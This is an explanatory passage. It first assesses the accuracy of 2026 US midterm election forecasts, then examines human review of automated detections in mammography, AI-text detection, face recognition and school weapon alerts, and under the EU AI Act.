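| Decision Desk HQ | 84% | – |

Nate Silver, whose site is Silver Bulletin, built a model with Eli McKown-Dawson that also covered races for governor (Silver and McKown-Dawson, 2026, *FLIPR 2026 midterm election forecast*).

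Morris was grading a forecast that FiftyPlusOne sells to customers. In Morris's scoring, FiftyPlusOne had the best Brier score for House control, 0.0003, compared with 0.026 for Decision Desk HQ. Silver Bulletin had the best score for the Senate, 0.032, compared with 0.043 for FiftyPlusOne. Silver Bulletin also ranked first overall on six measures, with FiftyPlusOne second. Both prediction markets scored worse than Silver Bulletin and FiftyPlusOne on control of either chamber.

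Expert raters, who label races from safe to toss-up, were slower to see the Democrats' gains. In June, Sabato's Crystal Ball still favoured Republicans to hold the Senate (Fox News, 2026). FiftyPlusOne found a similar pattern in five earlier midterms, where the party out of power finished about 5 points ahead, on average, in seats that raters still called toss-ups 180 days before the election.

The New York Times scored the forecasts independently, race by race. Morris (2026), in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster*, reports that this analysis ranked FiftyPlusOne ahead of other forecasters and the markets over the whole campaign. The markets did better on individual races in the final days. This comparison is more trustworthy than a self-assessment, but it covers the same single election.

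### How little one election says about calibration

When one party wins every contest, the forecaster who was most confident in that party gets the best score. Someone who had given the party a 100% chance of winning each chamber would have outscored everyone in the table, even if their reasoning was poor.

A Democratic House was only 0.98/0.84, or 1.17, times as probable under FiftyPlusOne's forecast as under Decision Desk HQ's, and a likelihood ratio that close to 1 is weak evidence. A reader who thought the two equally likely to be right beforehand should now put FiftyPlusOne's chance at 54%. Even ten House elections, which take twenty years, might not be enough to tell which is right. If a forecaster always gives the favourite a 98% chance but the favourite really wins 84% of the time, there is still a 17% chance that all ten favourites win.

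Morris points out that FiftyPlusOne's forecasts for control of both chambers beat Kalshi's on all 95 days from 1 August. Those forecasts were all about the same two outcomes, so the 95 days are not independent tests. A forecaster who stays slightly more favourable to the eventual winner will score better every day.

Counting individual races helps less than it seems to, for a similar reason. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) uses elections as an example of correlated events, in which a common factor affects every race and local factors affect only neighbouring ones. In 2026, a forecaster who happened to lean towards Democrats would have looked better in most close races at once.

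The forecasts were less accurate about the size of the win. FiftyPlusOne's *Election forecast* (2026), from 3 August, predicted a Democratic lead of 7 points, plus or minus 5, and between 211 and 253 House seats. The actual lead and seat count both fell just outside those ranges. Ebanks and colleagues predicted a median of 239 House seats if the national polls were right, which was well short of the actual number.

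Tests on many past elections provide more evidence about calibration. In FiftyPlusOne's tests, favourites lost 83 of 2,129 races, and candidates given a 75% chance won about 82% of the time, so the model was slightly too cautious about individual seats. Morris was careful to use only earlier data for each forecast, but people who design a model already know how those elections ended. FiftyPlusOne gives polls extra weight where they disagree sharply with the structural forecast, partly because this would have helped in the 2012 Senate races, so the 2012 test is no longer entirely fair.

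### Where judgement comes in

A forecaster must first decide what to expect before seeing polls. In July, FiftyPlusOne assumed that the party out of power would gain another 1.7 points by November, the average movement in midterms from 1998 to 2022. On election day, its House forecast typically gives polls about half the weight, the structural model 40% and expert ratings 10%, while four months earlier the structural model gets the most weight. FiftyPlusOne bases these weights on each component's past accuracy. This is reasonable, but the components are less independent than the formula for combining them requires, because expert raters also read the polls and FiftyPlusOne adjusts their ratings using the generic ballot.

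Human experts sometimes proposed a different prior. Brookings' *Democrats on track to outperform 2026 House forecasts* argued that Trump draws out supporters only when he is on the ballot, and that Democrats now have more of the educated voters who turn out in midterms. The argument was right about the direction, and it named facts that a model trained on older elections could underrate.

Forecasters also disagree about which polls to use. *A field guide to 2026 election forecasts* (Rakich, 2026) explains that choosing and averaging polls differently can put different candidates ahead in the same race. FiftyPlusOne excludes polls with AI-generated respondents and shifts party-funded polls about 2 points towards the other side. The Argument's *Split Ticket 2026 Midterms Model* (2026) starts with polls of registered voters and weights them by pollster quality. It also applies its own likely-voter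 screen to survey responses, so the forecast depends on the forecaster's view of turnout as well as the pollsters'.

FiftyPlusOne leaves out prediction markets because traders read the forecasts, and adding prices that already reflect the model would count the same evidence twice. This is a good reason for caution, but prices may still contain new information. The markets did better than the forecasts on individual races in the final days, which suggests that their prices did.

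Forecasters disagree most sharply over whether to correct polls for the direction of past errors. In August 2026 the Republican pollster Patrick Ruffini published a chart in which summer Senate polls had overestimated Democrats by about 6 points on average over four election cycles. Morris (2026), in *Are the polls overestimating Democrats again?*, accepted the pattern but argued that using it to predict the next bias "only works until it doesn't". Two of the four cycles, 2020 and 2024, accounted for much of the average, and in 2022 the final polls had erred the other way. Subtracting 6 points in 2026 would have moved the forecast away from the result. Morris does accept some directional correction, since FiftyPlusOne includes an expected summer gain for the party out of power, but that correction is based on seven midterms rather than four elections of mixed types.

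If the direction of the error is unpredictable, forecasters can still choose how large an error to allow. FiveThirtyEight's 2024 presidential model predicted an error about as large as in 2020, equally likely in either direction, and gave each candidate roughly a 50% chance. Critics called such forecasts a way of never being wrong. *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* (2025) defends them. The leads in all seven swing states were under 4 points, so an error of that size would give all seven to Trump if it went one way and to Kamala Harris if it went the other. The model thus clearly predicted that a sweep was quite possible despite the close polls, and Trump did win all seven.

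Morris gave the same kind of range before the 2026 vote, as quoted in Political Wire's *The Final Forecasts* (2026). Democrats would win 54 Senate seats if polls erred as they did in the 2018 and 2022 midterms, but only 50, one short of a majority, if polls erred as they did in recent presidential years. Ebanks and colleagues go further by letting visitors to ElectIt replace the historical polling error with their own and see how the odds change.

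## Human review of automated detections

A wrong detection can lead to someone losing a job or being arrested, so organisations often have a person check a detection before anyone acts on it. The value of this check depends on the reviewer's error rates and on whether they have evidence the detector lacked.

### What a reviewer adds to a detector

Suppose a detector scans a million items, of which 0.1% are true cases. It flags 90% of the true cases and 1% of the others. A careful reviewer then confirms 90% of the true flags and clears 95% of the false ones. A hasty reviewer also confirms 90% of the true flags but clears only 50% of the false ones.

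| | True cases | Others | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the detector | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Confirmed by the careful reviewer | 810 | 500 | 62% |
| Confirmed by the hasty reviewer | 810 | 4,995 | 14% |

The careful reviewer confirms 90% of true detections and 5% of false ones, so a confirmation from them has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.05, or 18. The hasty reviewer's confirmation has a ratio of only 1.8. An organisation has to measure these rates on flagged items, because items that mislead the detector are often harder for people too.

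Neither reviewer finds the 100 true cases that the detector missed, and each wrongly clears 90 that the detector caught. With either reviewer, the detector and reviewer together find 81% of the true cases, compared with 90% for the detector alone. Reviewing all 10,890 flags at two minutes each would take 363 hours, and more than nine in ten flags are false alarms.

### Review designs and the errors they catch

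Checking every flag is only one way to use a reviewer's time. Other designs catch different errors:

| Design | Errors it can catch | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Checking every flag | False alarms | Missed cases |
| Reading blind, before seeing the score | False alarms that an informed reviewer would accept | Errors that the item itself invites |
| Adding a second reader | One reader's oversights | Errors that both readers make |
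| Deferring uncertain cases to a person | Errors near the threshold | Confident errors |
| Auditing a random sample of unflagged cases | Missed cases in the sample, and a high miss rate overall | Most individual missed cases |

A reviewer who receives only flagged items knows what the detector decided, even without seeing a score. To keep the review blind, the organisation has to mix in unflagged items, which adds work but also serves as an audit of the detector.

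The benefit of a second reader depends on the rule for disagreements. Suppose two careful reviewers check the flags in the example and make independent errors. If both must confirm a flag, 97% of the confirmed flags are true, but the process misses 271 of the 1,000 true cases. If one confirmation is enough, it misses 109, but 48% of the confirmed flags are true. As a compromise, breast screening programmes often have two radiologists read each mammogram and discuss the cases on which they disagree. In *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a study of 257,671 Danish mammograms, the first reader alone found 63.7% of cancers, while double reading with arbitration found 73.9%. Specificity was about 98% either way.

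Software can also serve as the second or third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which software read each mammogram alongside two radiologists who could not see its result. A high score from the software sent the case to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had marked it, so the software could catch cancers both had missed. This worked better than conventional double reading.

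Deferral saves the most time when the detector's confidence scores are reliable. It fails when distribution shift makes the detector give wrong outputs high confidence, as in the experiments with corrupted satellite images.

An audit of unflagged cases needs a large sample if true cases are rare. In the example, only about one unflagged item in 9,900 is a missed case. A random sample of 3,000 would probably contain none, and finding none would still be compatible with nearly 1,000 missed cases, which would put the detector's sensitivity below 50%. Sampling more heavily just below the threshold helps. If 80 of the 100 missed cases are among the 20,000 items with the next-highest scores, a sample of 3,000 from that group will contain 12 on average. The organisation still needs to check some of the lowest-scoring items, because the detector may give low scores to a whole type of case.

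### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, where they miss something the system did not flag. Errors of commission can make a careful reviewer hasty, while errors of omission matter when people also read unflagged cases.

In the best-known medical experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists rated mammograms with help from a system that was set up to give some wrong ratings. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, about 80% of the radiologists' ratings were correct when the advice was right. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, 24.8% among moderately experienced ones and 45.5% among the most experienced. These figures compare right advice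 with wrong advice, so part of the drop comes from losing helpful advice rather than from being misled. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that included a baseline, and wrong advice reduced accuracy significantly below it.

Other experiments found weaker effects. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own field, and bias was much smaller in the other studies that did the same. Many of the remaining studies used online workers, who are paid by the task and have little reason to check advice carefully.

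People can also trust a system too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested people at the US military academy at West Point and members of the public. In both groups, people rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The experiment did not test errors of omission. A reviewer who trusts the system too much will clear fewer false alarms, and one who trusts it too little will confirm fewer true cases, so an organisation has to measure both kinds of error.

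The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested annotations. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions if a correction took extra work or if they had a more favourable view of AI. Reviewers will therefore tend to confirm detections if confirming takes one click and clearing requires a written reason.

Explanations are a less dependable remedy. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) recommends explanations that make users evaluate a result instead of accepting it. But *Trusting the Tool* cites experiments in which explanations increased over-reliance, and others in which they reduced it because checking the answer was easier than doing the task alone. An explanation that points to a visible lump may therefore help a radiologist more than a fluent paragraph about a risk score, which may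 persuade the radiologist without helping them check the score.

### Blind against informed review

*Trusting the Tool* also reports that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before seeing it. But in a 2022 experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, in which veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI help, those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

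Reviewers who record an answer before seeing the classifier's output can still gain false confidence afterwards. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms before they saw the AI output. When they then changed a rating, they gave mixed reasons, including that the AI output had helped them notice something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own judgement. An organisation should therefore keep both the first and final answers, because the first is the more independent evidence.

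### Missed cases when true cases are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 laboratory study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images missed 7% of the tools they were looking for when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely find anything give up sooner and need stronger evidence before they report a target.

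*Reader bias in breast cancer screening* shows a similar effect with real mammograms. The study used 758 examinations, half of them from women with cancer, and compared radiologists' readings with the original screening decisions, which were made when nearly all the women being screened were healthy.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study, half the cases cancer, no AI | 81% | 67% |
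| Study, half the cases cancer, with AI | 75% | 86% |

In the study, radiologists found more cancers but raised many more false alarms, as if they had lowered their threshold. The AI, which its developers had calibrated for ordinary screening, partly reversed this shift. With the AI, radiologists missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed without it.

Distribution shift can also affect reviewers. Someone who applied the specificity from the balanced study to ordinary screening would expect radiologists to recall a third of healthy women for further tests, but they had actually recalled fewer than 2% of those in the sample. Reviewers' error rates, like those of classifiers, should be measured on a realistic mix of cases.

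A detector can reduce the problem for people who review flagged items. In the first example, true cases make up 0.1% of all items but 8% of flags, so these reviewers see a true case about once every dozen items. The problem gets worse for people who review unflagged items, because true cases are even rarer there than in the full set. Airports deal with this by inserting fictitious weapons into some X-ray images, which keeps targets from becoming too rare and lets airports measure how many the screeners miss.

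### The Swedish mammography trial

In the Swedish screening programme, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could help decide which mammograms needed the second reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in south-west Sweden to AI-supported screening or standard double reading.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7.2% that scored 10. The software labelled the top 1.2% as extra-high risk, and radiologists had instructions to recall the women in this group unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

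The review was partly blind. Radiologists could see the risk score from the start, but the marks on suspicious areas stayed hidden until they chose to display them, which they were supposed to do only at the end of the reading. The researchers hoped the score would make radiologists more alert when cancer was likely and less prone to false alarms when it was not.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reported the main result, which concerned interval cancers. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a negative screening and before the next one is due. The table combines the results of both papers.

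| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings, found 29% more cancers and raised almost the same number of false alarms. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower, but the 95% confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial did not show a reduction. The upper limit was below 1.20, the highest ratio the researchers had set as acceptable, so they could conclude that the rate was not much worse. The AI-supported group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48).

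The rise in sensitivity needs careful reading because the calculation includes only known cancers. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI-supported group and 93 in the other, bringing the known cancers to about 420 and 355. Random assignment should have made the true numbers similar. Some of the surplus may be chance, and much of it probably consists of cancers that standard reading would have found at a later screening. Some may be cancers that would never have caused harm. All of these would raise the measured sensitivity. The findings of Hernström and colleagues are somewhat reassuring, since most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and low-grade cancers still confined to the milk ducts did not increase.

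Despite their instructions, radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women whom the software had given an extra-high score. Of the women recalled in the AI-supported group, only 30.5% had cancer. A programme can tolerate this because a recall led to further tests rather than treatment, and a tissue sample provides much stronger evidence than another look at the same image.

In MASAI, every mammogram still had at least one human reader, which protected women with low scores. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, 252 of 1,254 cancers had a score below 10, and 26 had the lowest possible score. Screening had found 69 of the 252, but only one of the two radiologists had noticed anything suspicious in 21 of these. A single reader might have missed about half of those 21. The benefits of the software in MASAI evidently outweighed such missed cancers.

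The trial tested the scores, the hidden marks and the second readings together, so it can't show how much of the gain came from each. It used one software product and one make of X-ray machine, in a region with low recall rates. Another programme would have to check whether the scores still sort women correctly on its own equipment.

### The evidence available to a reviewer

A second look at the same input can correct some of a detector's mistakes, but other evidence is usually worth more:

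| Detection | Same evidence again | More independent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Text written by AI | The text, other detectors | Drafts, version history, a conversation with the writer |
| Face match | The camera image, a witness who judges the resemblance | Phone location, alibi, fingerprints |
| Weapon on camera | The flagged image | Another camera angle, a report from someone nearby |

#### Detectors of AI-written text

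Good detectors now rarely flag ordinary human writing. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested Pangram 4, a commercial detector, on 20,100 web pages from a control period that should contain almost no AI text. Pangram flagged two pages, while an open model flagged 1,593, or 7.9%. Suppose that AI wrote 5% of 10,000 submissions to a magazine, and that each detector catches 90% of the AI-written ones. At Pangram's error rate, there would be 450 correct flags and about one false flag. At the open model's error rate, there would be about 750 false flags for the same 450 correct ones, so only 37% of flags would be right.

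Those error rates may not hold for other writers. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) recounts a 2023 study of seven detectors, one of which flagged nearly 98% of English-test essays by Chinese students, while native speakers' texts rarely triggered the detectors. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detector company Turnitin replied that it had found a significant difference only for texts shorter than its 300-word minimum. That paper says the evidence of a similar problem for autistic writers was anecdotal. Detectors have improved since 2023, so the 98% figure is weak evidence about current products. But two false flags on 20,100 web pages don't establish that the error rate is low for a particular group of students.

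Sensitivity also varies with the type of text. Pangram 4 caught only 71% of AI-written texts in languages other than English. The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* reports that the research group Epoch AI tested three detectors and found that they detected plain AI text almost perfectly. When the language model imitated a particular author, the detectors missed up to one text in five, and in scientific writing they missed 24% to 29%.

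Many disputes are about the definition of AI-written text. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on scientific abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Neither detector flagged any of the originals. After an AI lightly edited the abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. Whether these are false positives depends on whether the rules allow such editing. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very low false positive rates on essays from before ChatGPT, but much higher rates if a "mixed" label also counted as AI use. A university that forbids only wholly AI-written work should not treat a "mixed" label as proof.

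Reviewers of AI-detection flags often have little independent evidence. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* points out that an AI detector can't cite anything comparable to the copied source that a plagiarism checker can show. A reviewer who rereads the text is looking again at the style that triggered the flag. Running several detectors helps less than it seems to, since they may all react to the same style.

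NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes a ghostwriter, Sally McGraw, whose prospective client told her that multiple detectors had flagged her writing sample. McGraw says she wrote it herself and lost the job because of the flags, while the client says the decision was based on experience and fit. NPR's account does not suggest that anyone examined drafts. McGraw now avoids dashes and some sentence structures, and sometimes leaves out commas. If many writers do the same, the use of detectors will have helped cause a distribution shift in the text they classify.

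Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, told NPR that detectors could help overwhelmed editors if those editors check the findings, but that suspicion should lead to a rejection rather than an accusation. This limits the harm of a false flag, although a writer rejected without explanation has no chance to offer drafts as evidence of authorship.

#### Face recognition and wrongful arrests

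Police use face recognition to search a database for people who resemble someone on camera. The search typically returns the most similar faces even if the culprit is not in the database. Among millions of photographs, the best match may then be an innocent person who looks very much like the culprit.

Asking a witness to confirm a facial recognition match adds little evidence, because the software selected the suspect for their resemblance to the culprit. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the top match is the culprit, and that a witness would pick the real culprit from a set of photographs 60% of the time. If the witness would pick an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time, their choice has a likelihood ratio of 6 and raises the probability to 72%. If the witness would pick an innocent lookalike half the time, the ratio is 1.2 and the probability rises only to 34%.

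In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Software had matched a blurry image from the shop's camera to his old driving licence photograph. A security contractor who had seen only the video, not the theft itself, then picked Williams from six photographs, so the second identification came from the same images as the first. In 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after a face match and an identification by the victim. Woodruff was eight months pregnant. The carjacking had happened less than three weeks earlier, and nobody had described the woman involved as pregnant.

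The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that at least eight Americans had been wrongfully arrested after facial recognition matches, and that 15 police departments had arrested people identified this way without independent evidence linking them to the crime. Under a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, who was wrongfully arrested after such a match, Detroit police may not arrest someone on a match alone, or on a match followed only by a photo line-up. A witness may pick the suspect from a line-up because of the same resemblance that produced the match, so the rule requires officers to find other evidence.

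#### The weapon alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, an AI system that searches school camera footage for guns raised an alert at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. A 16-year-old student outside the school was holding a crisp packet. Police officers arrived with guns drawn, made him kneel, handcuffed him and found no weapon.

The school district's security staff looked at the images, saw no weapon and cancelled the alert. They needed no independent evidence, because people can often recognise a harmless object that software mistakes for a gun. But their verdict did not reach everyone who had received the alert. The principal reportedly hadn't realised that it had been cancelled and, according to the principal's letter to families, then reported the matter to the school's police officer, who called for support.

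The system's maker, Omnilert, acknowledged the false positive but said the system had worked as intended, because its purpose was to flag possible threats for people to verify quickly. This defence is reasonable for the software, but not for the whole process. Guns are so rare in schools that even a very accurate detector will raise mostly false alarms, so the process has to work well when an alert is false. As in missile warning, waiting for every check could be fatal if the threat is real, but here the check had already happened. Automatically sending the cancellation to everyone who received the alert, including the police, would have caused no delay.

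### Legal duties of oversight in the EU

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the law mentions by name.

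A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as finding a person in a crowd by their face. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The Act's preamble explains that this is because an incorrect match has serious consequences.

The two-person rule's value depends on how independent the two checks are. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 30% of false matches, two independent reviewers would both confirm 9%. But when two faces look alike, the resemblance could mislead both reviewers. If the second confirmed 80% of the false matches that the first did, 24% would pass both checks. The article requires separate verification but does not require the second person to use different evidence. It also allows an exception for law enforcement, where a false match can lead to an arrest, and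 for migration, border control and asylum, if the rule is disproportionate under EU or national law.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk uses in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems in use before those dates are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

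### Does review legitimise poor systems?

In 2022, Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable. An agency can answer any criticism of its software by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, that person may also take the blame for a system they could hardly control, a situation the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

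The hasty reviewer in the first example illustrates Green's point. A person formally approves every detection, yet 86% of the approved detections are false. Practitioners quoted in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, likewise warn that oversight cannot solve every problem and depends on the reviewer's training and authority.

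One reply is that review can be tested like any other part of a system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist would show that the hasty reviewer is in place and can clear flags, but not that the reviewer clears too few. MASAI, one of the costly experiments, showed that people and software together can outperform the previous arrangement. Green's own proposal is compatible with such testing, since it would require agencies to provide evidence for both the algorithm and the planned oversight before using them.

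Green's criticism therefore seems right about oversight that nobody has measured, but not about oversight in general. But most organisations can't run a trial with 100,000 participants, and reviewers' behaviour can change after a test. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study in which judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their old habits.

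A small, regular test can still expose the worst reviews. An organisation could mix 50 flags known to be false into a reviewer's ordinary work. The careful reviewer would clear about 47 of them and the hasty one about 25, a difference far too large to be chance. Adding 50 known true cases would show whether a reviewer clears false flags only by clearing nearly every flag.
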